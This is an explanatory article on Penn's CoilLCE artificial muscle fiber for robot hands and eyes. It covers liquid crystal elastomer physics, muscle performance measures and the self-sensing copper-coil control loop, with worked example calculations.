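# The University of Pennsylvania's Artificial Muscles for Robot Hands and Eyes (November 2026)

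## What was announced, and what a robot needs from an artificial muscle

Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania reported CoilLCE, an artificial muscle fiber for robots, in the journal *Advanced Functional Materials* in November 2026. An artificial muscle is a material or soft device that shortens, bends or twists when driven, without a rotating motor. The Penn fiber combines a liquid crystal elastomer (LCE), a rubber that contracts when heated, with a little graphene and a thin copper coil that heats the rubber and serves as its sensor. In one demonstration, the fibers moved the fingers of a robot hand, which struck piano keys with varying force. In the other, they turned a pair of robotic eyes and held them in position.

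Shu Yang, a professor of materials science and engineering, and Cynthia Sung, an associate professor of mechanical engineering, led the work with two students, Ziyun Zhang and Xuelin Wu, according to Футуро's *Штучні м’язи забезпечують роботам точне керування*, a Ukrainian translation of the university's statement. The Turkish daily Sabah covered the news in *Bilim dünyasında şok gelişme* (2026), dated 14 November. A day later, DeGeurin (2026) wrote in *Scientists created artificial, life-like muscles for humanoid robots* that the study had been published that week.

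The equipment was more modest than headlines like that one might suggest. TechSpot's *Robots can do backflips but can't hold a gaze* (2026) describes a 3D-printed hand and two eyeballs on ball joints inside printed shells. The piano was a toy, according to Posch's *Self-Sensing Artificial Muscles From Liquid Crystal Elastomer With Graphene* (2026). None of the accounts describes a complete humanoid robot, and Zhang says in Newsroom America's *Penn Engineering Develops Artificial Muscles for Precise Robot Control* (2026) that the next challenge is bringing more of the muscles together into integrated systems.

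### Why humanoid robots run on motors

An actuator is the part of a machine that turns energy into movement, and in most humanoid robots it is an electric motor. The motor spins fast but with little turning force, so a gearbox trades speed for force. A sensor on the shaft measures the angle, which lets the controller stop the joint anywhere and keep it there. This precision is the main reason to stay with rigid parts. Even Ryan Truby, who works on soft robot bodies, acknowledges in a statement from Northwestern University (2025) that rigid materials and mechanisms enable precise motion for specific tasks.

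Motors also need only a battery, some wires and a small circuit, whereas many soft actuators depend on pumps, valves or high-voltage supplies that are awkward to carry on an untethered robot. *Architected Soft Actuators for Artificial Musculoskeletal Systems* describes a soft printed muscle that avoids this extra hardware by using an ordinary servo motor (a small motor with built-in position control). The muscle can push as well as pull, with loads up to 17 times its nominal weight. A motor can therefore drive a soft body if the robot has room for the motor.

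A finger or an eye socket often has no room for a motor. *Design and Force/Angle Independent Control of a Bionic Mechanical Ankle* notes that a motor usually also needs gears and a transmission, which add mass and lower the energy the whole unit delivers for its weight. Designers can move the motors into the palm or forearm and have them pull on cords, as muscles pull on tendons. This frees space in the finger but not in the hand as a whole. According to a University of Colorado Boulder page on prosthetic hands (2020), tendon-driven designs produce natural-looking movement but still depend on a motor and need extra room for the connections between motor and tendon. The problem grows with the number of independent movements. A humanlike face, the future use that the Penn statement singles out, would need dozens of small muscles working together in a confined space.

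In *How twisted fibers could help robots move nimbly* (2025), Lamuta, a mechanical engineer at the University of Iowa, blames the stop-and-go gait of many robots on their actuators, whose rotors, stators, pistons and valves bear little resemblance to muscle. Motor control also contributes, so the hardware is probably not the whole explanation.

Describing humanoids in November 2026, DeGeurin wrote that most large robots still relied on bulky, rigid motors, which suit walking and lifting, and that machines able to dance had trouble folding laundry or holding a gaze. TechSpot made the same point but linked to DeGeurin's article, so it is hardly independent evidence, and neither compared measurements of different hands. *A Review of Recent Advances in Soft Robotic Dexterous Hands* (Ma, 2025) gives a more technical account of hands as of December 2025. The classic drives for soft hands are still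 air-filled chambers and motors that pull tendons, and both have improved. The motors are now small, high-torque servos, some textile bellows are rated for millions of cycles, and valves respond within milliseconds. Newer hands use liquid-filled electric pouches, LCEs heated by light, or strips of living muscle. An artificial muscle for hands therefore has to compete with motors that are getting smaller and stronger.

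### How engineers measure a muscle

Most of the measures can be explained with one imaginary fiber that is 100 mm long, has a cross-section of 1 mm², and lifts a 10-gram weight by 20 mm. The first three definitions below follow the formulas in *Multi-Mode Pneumatic Artificial Muscles Driven by Hybrid Positive-Negative Pressure* (2026).

Strain is the change in length divided by the starting length. The fiber shortens by 20 mm out of 100, a strain of 20%.

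Stress is force divided by the cross-sectional area it acts on. Ten grams weigh about 0.1 newton, which over 1 mm² is a stress of 0.1 megapascal (MPa). Because stress accounts for thickness, engineers can use it to compare a thread with a thigh muscle.

Work density is the mechanical work done in one contraction per unit of volume or mass. Lifting 0.1 newton through 0.02 metres takes 0.002 joule. The fiber's volume is 100 mm³, so its work density is 20 kilojoules per cubic metre (kJ/m³). When the load stays constant through the stroke, work density also equals stress times strain, here 0.1 MPa × 0.20 = 0.02 MPa, or 20 kJ/m³.

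Artificial muscles tend not to combine high strain with high stress. Nanowerk's *Dual cross-linked polymer design enables soft artificial muscles with record work density* (2026) explains that a soft polymer that stretches far produces little force, while one stiff enough to produce force barely moves. Work density is useful because it reflects both strain and stress.

Response time is the time between a command and the finished movement. Suppose the fiber takes 1 second to shorten when heated and 4 seconds to cool and lengthen again. A full cycle then takes 5 seconds, so the fiber can complete 0.2 cycles per second, or 0.2 hertz. Engineers often quote this frequency, called the bandwidth. *Data-driven Actuator Selection for Artificial Muscle-Powered Robots* (2021) describes it as a fair standard for every type of artificial muscle, whatever its scale or motion. The paper also warns that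 a few numbers can't represent a muscle's overall performance well, because precision, robustness and cost matter too and many of the properties depend on one another.

The last term is "antagonistic pair", which means two muscles that pull in opposite directions, one stretching as the other shortens. A joint that has to move both ways needs such a pair because a muscle fiber can pull but not push. MIT News describes a woven biceps and triceps of this kind that bend a robotic arm. Turning a pulley with a radius of 10 mm by 30 degrees would require one fiber to shorten by about 5.2 mm while its partner stretches by the same amount. At 20% strain, the shortening fiber must be at least 26 mm long, which is a constraint inside a small head. The partner must survive repeated stretching, so the fibers need to be tough as well as strong.

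### Human muscle as the yardstick

Most papers on artificial muscle compare their results with mammalian skeletal muscle. *HASEL Artificial Muscles for a New Generation of Lifelike Robots* explains that they do so because natural muscle does well in every measure, though it leads in none, and because it regenerates. The lifetime in the table comes from that article. The figures for strain in use and work density come from *Skeletal Muscle Fibers Inspired Polymeric Actuator by Assembly of Triblock Polymers*, and those for power and efficiency come from *Do robots outperform humans in human-centered domains?*. The last two papers give the same values for stress.

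| Measure | Human or mammalian skeletal muscle |
|---|---|
| Strain in normal use | about 20% |
| Stress, sustained | about 0.1 MPa |
| Stress, peak | up to 0.35 MPa |
| Work density, typical | 8 kJ/m³ |
| Work density, maximum | 40 kJ/m³ |
| Power, continuous (biceps) | 50 watts per kilogram |
| Power, peak | 100–400 watts per kilogram |
| Efficiency (biceps) | about 40% |
| Lifetime | about a billion cycles |

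Muscle normally shortens by about 20% because the joints restrict it, but Nanowerk uses roughly 40% as the benchmark for strain. An artificial muscle with 30% strain therefore beats natural muscle only if its makers compare it with the lower figure. Comparisons of stress also depend on the figure used, since a muscle's peak stress is more than three times what it can sustain. A muscle with a cross-section of 10 cm² could pull with 350 newtons for a moment but hold only about 100, roughly the weight of a 10-kilogram load. The sustained figure is the relevant one for a hand that grips or an eye that fixes on something.

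### The families of artificial muscle

Artificial muscles are usually classified by what drives them. *Empowering artificial muscles with intelligence* (Oh, Chong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes muscles driven by air pressure, electricity, light, chemicals, magnetism and heat. Five broad families cover the cases relevant here.

Heat-driven muscles contract when they warm up and return to their original length as they cool. They include the LCE and the twisted and coiled fiber that Lamuta describes, which a hobbyist can make from fishing line with a hand drill and an oven. When the coil warms, the line thickens, untwists and shortens. Such muscles can lift more than 10,000 times their own weight on a few watts, but they waste most of their energy as heat. Science in the Classroom's *Self-Healing Robot Muscles* puts the efficiency of inexpensive polymer fibers at 1.32% and calls them difficult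 to control.

Electric-field muscles use the attraction between charged surfaces to squeeze or slide a soft structure. The HASEL muscle, in which electrodes squeeze a liquid-filled pouch, has reached a stress of 0.3 MPa, a contraction of 24% and an efficiency of 21%. It responds quickly, at up to about 126 hertz, but lasts around a million cycles, a thousandth of natural muscle's lifetime. In October, *Minuscule Swiss fiber motor keeps robots squishy and pliable* (Coxworth, 2026) described a related device, an electrostatic motor in the form of a thin, flexible fiber. The motor's Swiss inventors wanted one that would not stiffen a soft robot.

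Fluid-driven muscles change shape when pressurized gas or liquid fills them. They are naturally compliant and adaptable to many tasks, but they need a source of pressure, usually a compressor or pump with tubing, and the flow through the tubing limits their speed and efficiency.

Magnetic muscles contain magnetic particles in a soft polymer, so an external magnetic field can bend, stretch or twist them without wires. A composite made at the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology in South Korea reached a strain of 86.4% and a work density of 1,150 kJ/m³, according to Nanowerk. That muscle also needs heat. A magnetic field can shape it while it is warm and soft, cooling locks the shape, and reheating releases the stored energy as a contraction. It kept more than 87% of its initial performance after 300 cycles, which is a short test compared with a billion cycles.

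Living-tissue muscles are grown cells that contract as they would in an animal but are attached to an artificial frame. ETH Zurich's *One small leap for a muscle, one giant step for robotics* (2026) presents muscle actuators strong enough to make small robots jump, swim, walk and grasp. The jumping robot is about 5 mm tall.

Some synthetic materials already far exceed human muscle in work density. Nanowerk reports about 800 kJ/m³ for the better liquid crystal elastomers (LCEs) and shape-memory polymers, twenty times the maximum for muscle, though the same article also says LCEs have a "modest energy output". Whichever description is right, work density alone does not show whether an artificial muscle can move a robot's finger or eye.

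### Muscles for force and muscles for control

The large muscles of the leg and back mainly have to produce force, but the small muscles of the hand and eye have to be precise and coordinated, whether to manipulate an object or to shift the gaze and hold it. In the university's statement, Zhang gave this as the reason for using the small muscles as models. These muscles spend much of their time partway through their range. A pianist's finger stops at the depth and pressure that the note requires, and an eye looking slightly to the left has to stay there.

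The body manages this partly by dividing a muscle into motor units, each made up of a nerve cell and the muscle fibers it controls. The nervous system recruits more units to make the muscle pull harder. Oh and colleagues give the example of the first dorsal interosseous, a small muscle between the thumb and index finger. It can bend the index finger or move it sideways, with a different pattern of recruitment for each.

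A single heat-driven fiber has no such units to switch on and off. The controller can only set how much heat goes in, and the fiber's length follows its temperature. Too much heat makes the fiber keep contracting, and too little lets it cool and lengthen toward its resting length. To hold a position halfway, the heating has to match the heat the fiber loses to its surroundings, which changes with air movement and with the warmth of nearby fibers in a crowded hand. If a fiber on the 10 mm pulley described earlier lengthens by 1 mm, the eye drifts almost 6 degrees off target.

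## How heat makes a liquid crystal elastomer contract

Ordinary rubber consists of long, flexible polymer chains joined here and there by crosslinks, chemical bonds that stop the chains from sliding past one another. When the rubber is not stretched, each chain curls into a loose, roughly round coil, because a chain can be curled in far more ways than it can be straight. Pulling on the rubber straightens the chains, and they curl up again when the pulling stops.

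An LCE is a rubber of this sort with stiff, rod-shaped molecular units built into it. In some LCEs the rods are links in the chains, and in others they hang from the chains on short flexible tethers. Terentjev (2025) explains in *Liquid Crystal Elastomers* that the proportion of rods must be low enough for them to turn but high enough for them to line one another up.

When the material is cool, the rods point in a common direction and pull the chains with them, which makes each coil longer in that direction and narrower across it. Heat makes the rods jostle until they lose their common direction. The chains can then curl back into round coils, and because crosslinks connect all the coils, the whole piece of rubber shortens along the direction the rods had pointed. Its volume hardly changes, so it also gets thicker. When the rubber cools, the rods line up again and it returns to its longer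 shape. *Liquid crystal elastomer actuators and sensors* (Lagerwall, 2023) likens an LCE to a rubber that is stretched by the ordering of its rods, without anyone having to pull on it.

An LCE has to get hot enough before it deforms much, as an experiment in *Liquid Crystal Elastomer-Liquid Metal Composite* (2023) shows. A magnetic field heated patches of liquid metal on an LCE structure. The centre passed 100 °C, enough for a strain of 30%, while the outer ring levelled off near 50 °C and barely deformed. A field three times as strong heated both parts above 100 °C, and the whole structure moved.

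### Fixing the alignment

If nothing aligns the rods while an LCE sets, the material as a whole does not contract when heated. According to Terentjev, the rods form regions one or two micrometres across, each aligned in its own direction, and the regions' changes of shape cancel out. The manufacturer therefore has to line up the rods and then make the alignment permanent.

The usual method is to crosslink the rubber in two steps. In *Spontaneous thermal expansion of nematic elastomers*, Tajbakhsh and Terentjev let about half of the crosslinks form in a solvent, then hung the soft strips under a load in an oven at 120 °C for more than five hours. The load lined up the chains while the remaining crosslinks locked them in place. Fibers are easier to align because drawing the soft material out, or pushing it through a nozzle, turns the rods along the fiber. Lagerwall describes fibers that a team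 drew by hand in 2003, which shortened by 30–35% when heated and could lift a 200-milligram weight.

### Where the idea came from

The French physicist Pierre-Gilles de Gennes laid the theoretical groundwork in papers of 1969 and 1975. Lagerwall found no statement in the later paper that such a rubber would contract on heating, though researchers often credit it with that prediction. De Gennes was considering the reverse effect, in which stretching the rubber brings its rods into order. Some chemists tried to make a similar material by soaking ordinary rubber in a liquid crystal, but Zentel, in *The very early days of LC-elastomers (their “invention”)*, recalls reading that the two separated on cooling. Heino Finkelmann and his colleagues in Clausthal-Zellerfeld, Germany, made the first LCE in 1981, apparently without drawing on de Gennes's work. Lagerwall writes that Finkelmann's group made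 the first uniformly aligned one ten years later, and that it grew 90% longer as it cooled. De Gennes and co-workers promoted the materials as artificial muscles in 1997.

### How much shorter the fiber gets

Physicists picture a polymer chain as a random walk, a path of many short steps in random directions. In an aligned LCE the steps are effectively longer along the alignment than across it. If ℓ∥ is the step length along the alignment and ℓ⊥ the step length across it, their ratio is r = ℓ∥/ℓ⊥. In the hot, disordered state the steps are equal in every direction and r = 1. The standard relation for the length change is

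λ = r^(1/3)

where λ is the length of the cool, ordered rubber divided by its length when hot.

The cube root comes from minimising the elastic energy. Suppose a hot piece of rubber becomes λ times as long as it cools. Its volume stays the same, so its width and depth each shrink by a factor of √λ. In the theory that Tajbakhsh and Terentjev use, the elastic energy is then proportional to

λ²/ℓ∥ + 2/(λℓ⊥)

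The left-hand term rises as the rubber gets longer, and the right-hand term rises as it gets shorter and wider. The energy is lowest where a small change in λ makes no difference to the sum, which happens when λ³ = ℓ∥/ℓ⊥.

For r = 3, λ is about 1.44. A fiber 100 mm long when cool therefore shortens to 100/1.44, or about 69 mm, once the order is gone, a contraction of about 31%. If it was 1 mm thick, it widens to 1.2 mm, which matters when several fibers share a narrow channel. Matching the 20% by which human muscle normally shortens would require an r of only about 2.

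Warner and Kutter, in *Uniaxial and biaxial soft deformations of nematic elastomers*, give values of r from 1.1 to 60 and observed values of λ from 1.03 to 4. The large figures can mislead because many papers give the change in length as a fraction of the hot length, whereas muscle strain is normally a fraction of the starting length, which here is the cool length. The 90% elongation of 1991 is equivalent to a 47% contraction. A fiber that quadruples in length on cooling, a 300% elongation, contracts by 75% on heating. Terentjev puts the range for most practical LCEs at 20–50%.

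### Why temperature alone does not fix the length

The formula describes a fiber with nothing hanging from it. But an LCE is a rubber, and a weight stretches it at any temperature. If the hot fiber in the example has a stiffness (Young's modulus) of 1 MPa and carries a stress of 0.1 MPa, about what human muscle can sustain, the load stretches it by roughly 10%, from 69 to 76 mm. The contraction from the original 100 mm is then 24% instead of 31%. Removing the load shortens the fiber by another 7 mm without any change in temperature.

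Tajbakhsh and Terentjev measured this by cooling one of their strips under stresses of 0, 30, 60 and 90 kilopascals (kPa). At a given temperature, the strip was longer under a heavier load. The load also shifted, by about 5 °C, the temperature at which the rods lost their order. When they clamped a strip at both ends so that it could not shorten and then heated it, it pulled increasingly hard on the clamps until it broke at about 100 kPa, which is no more than the stress muscle can hold. Later materials are much stronger. Wang (2022), in *Soft materials for soft robots*, measured more than 3 MPa in a thin LCE film.

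A fiber from Harvard behaved similarly, contracting more with more heating power and less with a heavier weight (Kotikian, Morales and colleagues, 2021, *Innervated, Self-Sensing Liquid Crystal Elastomer Actuators with Closed Loop Control*).

A fiber's length can also depend on its history, an effect known as hysteresis. For illustration, a fiber at 80 °C might measure 85 mm while warming up but 82 mm while cooling down, because its chains have not yet stretched out again. A controller that estimated length from temperature alone could be off by 3 mm.

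The effect varies greatly with the chemistry. In Tajbakhsh and Terentjev's experiments, an LCE with its rods on side branches showed no hysteresis when its temperature changed by half a degree per minute. A material that also contained many long chains with rods in the backbone showed very noticeable hysteresis at the same rate. Ohzono, Katoh and colleagues (2021), in *Internal constraints and arrested relaxation in main-chain nematic elastomers*, also report that stress in LCEs relaxes slowly, which sometimes prevents them from recovering their shape. This is a drawback because LCEs with rods in the backbone are now the mainstream type and tend to contract more.

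### Why cooling limits speed

The rods and chains respond quickly. Terentjev puts the relaxation of the rubber network at a fraction of a millisecond and attributes the slowness of thick LCEs to heat transfer. Heat has to travel through the rubber to the surface and then escape into the air. The rough calculation below compares how long these two steps take for a round fiber 1 mm thick in still air. It uses Wang's value for conductivity and assumes a density and specific heat typical of rubbery polymers.

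| Property | Value |
|---|---|
| Radius | 0.0005 m |
| Thermal conductivity | 0.6 W/(m·K) |
| Density | 1,200 kg/m³ |
| Specific heat | 1,700 J/(kg·K) |
| Heat loss from the surface | 40 W/(m²·K) |

The last value, 40 W/(m²·K), is also an assumption, and it includes the heat the fiber radiates. Wang uses 10 W/(m²·K) for a flat film, but a narrow fiber loses more heat per square millimetre because heat can spread into the air all around it.

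Heat takes roughly 0.85 second to spread through the fiber, which is the radius squared times density times specific heat, divided by conductivity. The fiber takes about 13 seconds to cool 63% of the way to room temperature in air. This time is density times specific heat times radius, divided by twice the surface heat-loss coefficient. With Wang's lower value for that coefficient, the same cooling would take about 50 seconds.

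Heat therefore reaches the surface more than ten times faster than the air can remove it. Doubling the fiber's thermal conductivity would halve the 0.85 seconds but leave the 13 seconds unchanged. The makers of the hand-drawn fibers of 2003 mixed carbon nanotubes into an LCE to spread heat faster, but Lagerwall says it is unclear whether this improved the response. Fillers that conduct heat well, such as graphene, mainly even out the temperature inside the fiber.

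An even temperature also matters because an LCE that is hotter on one side contracts more on that side and bends. Hon (2007), in *Thermal diffusion and bending kinetics in nematic elastomer cantilever*, estimated how fast heat spreads through an LCE by warming strips from one side and recording how their curvature changed over time.

Heating can be much faster than cooling, since a controller can supply more power. Warming 100 mm of the example fiber by 80 °C takes about 13 joules, so a heater inside it could do this in roughly a second with a little over 13 watts. The power supply cannot remove that heat, so in an antagonistic pair, the fiber that has just pulled may still be hot and short when its partner starts to pull the joint back.

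Making the fiber thinner helps most. At a tenth of the thickness, the cooling time falls to about 1.3 seconds if the surface loses heat at the same rate per unit area, and it is even shorter in practice because thin fibers lose heat faster. But a thinner fiber also exerts less force. At a stress of 0.1 MPa, the 1 mm fiber holds about 8 grams, while the thin one holds less than a tenth of a gram. A hundred thin fibers could replace the thick one, provided that air can still flow between them. Wang's films, which are 10 to 50 micrometers thick, kept up with heating pulses at about 6 hertz, though the bounce of the hanging weight helped.

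A fan that raised the surface heat loss to 200 W/(m²·K) could cut the 1 mm fiber's cooling time to 2–3 seconds. Water removes heat even faster, sometimes too fast for the material to work. Lagerwall describes 20-micrometre films of a related but more densely crosslinked material that bent when light warmed them. Under water, two of the three kinds of film stopped responding because the heat escaped before it could build up.

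An LCE with a high transition temperature (the temperature at which the rods lose their order) relaxes quickly once the heating stops, according to *Embedding Intelligence in Materials for Responsive Built Environment* (2021). In a room at 20 °C, the example fiber would take about 3 seconds to cool from 120 to 100 °C, but more than 6 seconds to cool from 70 to 50 °C. But the hotter fiber uses more power. Keeping 100 mm of it at 100 °C takes about one watt, even when the fiber isn't moving.

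LCEs are inefficient even among heat-driven muscles. Warming a gram of the rubber by 80 °C takes 136 joules, but Terentjev's example of a repeated heating and loading cycle yielded only about 0.02 joule of work per gram. Terentjev estimates that no LCE could deliver much more than 0.2 joule per gram, the most heat that the loss of order usually absorbs. That limit seems too low, or at least not universal, because Wang reports up to 0.455 joule per gram with the help of resonance, and the 800 kJ/m³ that Nanowerk gives for the better LCEs would be nearly 0.7 joule per gram. Even at that figure, only about half a percent of the heat would become useful work.

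### Why a heated fiber does not stop partway by itself

A constant heating power eventually brings a fiber to a steady length, and Kotikian and colleagues obtained a range of partial contractions by using different powers. But the 1 mm fiber would need nearly 40 seconds to get within 5% of its final temperature. To move it faster, a controller has to apply more power than the final position requires, then reduce it before the fiber overshoots.

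A partial contraction is also sensitive to small errors in temperature. The order parameter, S, measures how well the rods line up, from 0 for complete disorder to 1 for perfect alignment. Lagerwall approximates it as S = 0.27 × (T₀ − T)^0.25 for an LCE that loses its order at T₀ = 50 °C. For the simplest model of a chain, Tajbakhsh and Terentjev give r = (1 + 2S)/(1 − S). Combining these equations with λ = r^(1/3) gives the length at each temperature.

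| Temperature | S | r | Contraction from length at 20 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 0.63 | 6.1 | 0% |
| 30 °C | 0.57 | 5.0 | 7% |
| 40 °C | 0.48 | 3.8 | 15% |
| 45 °C | 0.40 | 3.0 | 21% |
| 49 °C | 0.27 | 2.1 | 30% |
| 50 °C | 0 | 1 | 45% |

A third of the total contraction happens in the last degree before the transition. Real LCEs change more gradually, because the crosslinks spread the transition over a range of temperatures, but they are also most sensitive near it. *Theoretical and experimental studies of photomechanical materials* (2019) gives a length change of about 0.4% per degree at room temperature and a much larger change per degree close to the transition.

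Suppose a constant current holds this idealised fiber at 45 °C in a room at 20 °C, and a draught increases its heat loss by a fifth. The fiber cools to about 41 °C, and its contraction falls from 21% to 16%. If warm neighbouring fibers instead reduce the heat loss by a fifth, the fiber warms to 51 °C and contracts fully, by 45%. Extra heat hardly changes the length of a fiber that is already fully hot, because it has no order left to lose.

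Holding the fiber partly contracted therefore takes continuous regulation. A temperature sensor would detect the effect of a draught but not a change in load, so a controller works better with a signal that tracks the length itself. The copper coil provides this signal in the Penn fiber.

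## The Penn fiber: how it is built and how it holds a position

The coil's signal is its electrical resistance, which changes as the coil heats the LCE around it. The graphene toughens the rubber so that it survives when an opposing muscle stretches it. Yang's laboratory had already used LCEs as actuators. In the university's statement, which Футуро translated, Yang calls them a good starting point but says the rubber alone was not enough.

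### Inside the fiber

Only Sabah gives figures for the recipe. It reports 0.25% graphene, as a multilayer powder, and a copper coil 50 micrometres in diameter. The 50 micrometres is probably the thickness of the wire, about that of a fine human hair. If the 0.25% is by weight, a fiber the size of those in the earlier examples (1 mm thick and 100 mm long) contains about a quarter of a milligram of graphene.

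The wire has to be coiled because copper can barely stretch or shorten. A straight wire can change length by perhaps 0.2% before it deforms permanently, while the rubber around it shortens by tens of percent. A straight wire would therefore either buckle or hold the fiber at its full length. In a coiled wire, the turns move closer together, as in a spring.

Coiling also fits more wire into the fiber, which raises its resistance. A straight 100 mm piece of 50-micrometre copper wire has a resistance of less than 1 ohm (Ω). A resistance of 10 Ω, the value in the examples below, requires about 1.2 metres of wire, or about 740 turns if each turn is half a millimetre across. This wire would weigh about 20 milligrams, roughly a fifth as much as the rubber. The turns would be about 0.13 mm apart, or 0.11 mm when the fiber shortens by 20%. If bare turns touched, the current would bypass part of the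 wire and the resistance would drop, so the wire presumably has an insulating coating. The accounts do not confirm this or give the coil's resistance or number of turns.

### Why the rubber must be soft as well as tough

A soft material takes little force to stretch, and a tough one absorbs a lot of energy before it tears. Yang says in DeGeurin's article that robotic muscles have to be both strong and flexible but that "these properties are rarely found in the same material". Adding crosslinks to a rubber, for example, makes the rubber stiffer but usually also makes it break at a smaller stretch.

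Softness matters in an antagonistic pair because the fiber that pulls must also stretch the resting one. On the 10 mm pulley described earlier, a turn of 30 degrees stretches the resting fiber by 5.2 mm, or about 5% if the fiber is 100 mm long. With a stiffness of 1 MPa, the resting fiber resists with about 0.04 newton. The pulling fiber supplies about 0.08 newton if it works at 0.1 MPa, so about half of its force goes into stretching the resting fiber and the rest is available to move a load. If the rubber were twice as stiff, the joint would stop just short of 30 degrees even with no load.

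The rubber has to withstand high forces when the joint stays still, as well as repeated stretching. If a controller heated both fibers at once to stiffen the joint, neither could shorten, and tension would build in both, as it did in the clamped strip that Tajbakhsh and Terentjev heated until it broke. The copper adds another weakness, since cracks tend to start where a stiff material meets a soft one.

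According to Футуро, graphene made the material softer and more resistant to wear, and TechSpot calls it softer and tougher. The softening is surprising because hard fillers normally stiffen rubber, as carbon black does in tyres. The accounts do not give a mechanism, but graphene flakes might interfere with the crosslinking and leave a looser network while still blocking cracks.

Sabah writes that the graphene tripled the fiber's *dayanıklılık* and made it as flexible as human skeletal muscle. The Turkish word can mean durability, strength or resistance to damage, so the figure may well refer to toughness, and it isn't evidence that a fiber survives three times as many contractions.

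Posch, writing for the electronics site Hackaday, says the graphene served mainly to increase toughness and thermal conductivity, and does not mention softness. Better conduction would bring the rubber's temperature closer to the coil's, but would hardly shorten the cooling time. If Sabah's figure of 0.25% is right, the gain in conductivity is probably modest.

### One wire as heater and thermometer

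Current passing through the coil heats it, an effect called Joule heating. The power is the square of the current times the resistance, so a quarter of an ampere through 12 Ω gives about 0.75 watt.

The resistance of copper rises as it warms, because the atoms vibrate more and get in the way of the electrons. Near room temperature the rise follows

R = R₂₀ × [1 + 0.0039 × (T − 20)]

where R₂₀ is the resistance at 20 °C and T is the temperature in °C. A coil of 10 Ω at 20 °C therefore has a resistance of about 12.4 Ω at 80 °C (12.36 Ω with the more exact coefficient of 0.00393, which the calculations below use). Each degree adds about 0.04 Ω.

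Copper is an unusual choice for a heater. Toasters and hair dryers use nichrome, an alloy of nickel and chromium whose resistance hardly changes with temperature. Between 20 and 80 °C, a 10 Ω nichrome coil would gain about 0.1 Ω, while a 10 Ω copper coil would gain more than 2 Ω. This makes copper a much better thermometer, though it takes more wire to reach a useful resistance.

The coil measures its own temperature, which differs slightly from that of the rubber. With the thermal conductivity assumed earlier, a coil half a millimetre across would be about 1.4 °C warmer than the surface of the 1 mm fiber while holding the fiber at 80 °C. Calibration can correct for this steady difference. But when 12 watts heat the fiber quickly, the difference is about 10 °C, so the contraction lags behind the change in resistance. Doubling the conductivity would halve both differences.

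### The control loop

In the university's statement, Wu says the team used the coil's resistance as the feedback signal and adjusted the heating power in real time to keep that resistance near a target. This control loop repeats four steps.

1. The power supply sends current through the coil, which warms the rubber.
2. The circuit measures the voltage across the coil and the current through it, and divides one by the other to get the resistance.
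3. The controller subtracts the measured resistance from the target.
4. If the resistance is too low, the controller raises the heating power, and if it is too high, the controller lowers it.

The controller changes the fiber's position by changing the target resistance. This requires first matching resistances to positions, for instance by heating the fiber in steps and measuring its length each time.

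The accounts do not include the control law, the rule that sets the heating power based on the error in step 3. Proportional-integral control is a common example of such a rule. The proportional part supplies power in proportion to the present error. The integral part adds up past errors, so its contribution grows as long as the resistance stays below the target.

If the proportional part supplies 5 watts for each ohm of error, on its own it would bring the example fiber to about 76 °C and leave it there, almost 4 °C short of the target. A hot fiber needs power all the time, but the proportional part supplies none when the error is zero, so the fiber settles where the remaining error produces just enough heat to replace what it loses. The table adds an integral part, which grows by 1 watt per second for each ohm of error, and follows the fiber from a cold start to a target of 12.36 Ω. The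 calculation uses the heat capacity and heat loss assumed earlier and treats the whole fiber as having a single temperature.

| Time | Resistance | Temperature | Heating power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10.00 Ω | 20 °C | 11.8 W |
| 1 s | 11.74 Ω | 64 °C | 4.4 W |
| 2 s | 12.30 Ω | 79 °C | 1.9 W |
| 4 s | 12.49 Ω | 83 °C | 0.8 W |
| 15 s | 12.37 Ω | 80 °C | 0.75 W |

The fiber gets close to the target in 2 seconds, instead of nearly 40 at constant power, then overshoots by about 3 °C before it settles. Other settings could reduce the overshoot, but they would usually make the fiber slower or less resistant to disturbances.

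The loop also corrects for the draught that moved the uncontrolled fiber in the earlier example. If the heat loss rises by a fifth while the power stays constant, the fiber cools from 80 to 70 °C. With this controller, it cools by only about 0.6 °C before the power rises to 0.9 watt and brings it back. The resistance changes by 0.02 Ω, so the measuring circuit has to be sensitive. It also needs good connections, because an extra 0.1 Ω in a solder joint would look like a rise of 2.5 °C.

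Feedback cannot speed up cooling, so even with perfect control the example fiber takes almost 9 seconds to cool from 80 to 50 °C in a 20 °C room.

According to Футуро, the loop lets the muscle stay partly contracted for a long time, but the accounts do not report exactly how long, or how far the muscle drifted. Sung calls this the first feedback control of its kind for LCE actuators, though Harvard's self-sensing actuator may be a counterexample.

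The Penn fiber applies to an LCE an idea similar to one already used in other heated muscles. *Inductance-Based Force Self-Sensing in Fiber-Reinforced Pneumatic Twisted-and-Coiled Actuators* (2026) cites earlier papers on twisted and coiled muscles, including one on controlling position through the muscle's own temperature signal and another on self-sensing in a Joule-heated polymer muscle.

Using one wire for both jobs is useful mainly because it saves space. TechSpot notes that there is no separate sensor to add or connect, which helps as muscles get smaller and sit closer together. A separate sensor would usually need its own wires, which in a face with dozens of muscles would take up room needed for the muscles.

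### What an accuracy of 2% could mean

Posch reports that sensing the muscle's state through the coil's resistance "turned out to be accurate to within about 2%". The article does not make clear what the percentage refers to, and the possible meanings differ greatly.

A 2% error in a resistance of 12.36 Ω is 0.25 Ω, which corresponds to about 6 °C. If the 2% refers only to the rise in resistance since the fiber was cold, the error is just over 1 °C. The 2% could also refer to the temperature in degrees Celsius, or to the fiber's movement. The table compares these interpretations for an example fiber that shortens evenly by 30 mm between 20 and 80 °C. Real LCEs contract less evenly, so the errors in length are approximate. The last column gives the resulting error for an eye on the 10 mm pulley.

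| 2% of what | Temperature error | Length error | Error in the eye's angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The resistance, 12.36 Ω | 6.3 °C | 3.1 mm | 18° |
| The temperature, 80 °C | 1.6 °C | 0.8 mm | 4.6° |
| The rise in resistance, 2.36 Ω | 1.2 °C | 0.6 mm | 3.4° |
| The full movement, 30 mm | – | 0.6 mm | 3.4° |

An 18-degree error would ruin a robot's gaze. Even a 3.4-degree error, which shifts the point of gaze by about 6 cm at a distance of 1 metre, would be noticeable to someone across a table. The error depends on the pulley and the fiber, so the Penn eyes may do better or worse than the example.

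The 2% figure also does not show whether the error is constant or varies from moment to moment. If the temperature reading is always 6 °C too high, the controller can still hold the fiber very still, because it keeps returning to the same resistance. The eye would point steadily in a slightly wrong direction, which calibration could correct. A varying error would make the eye wander.

### Temperature or position

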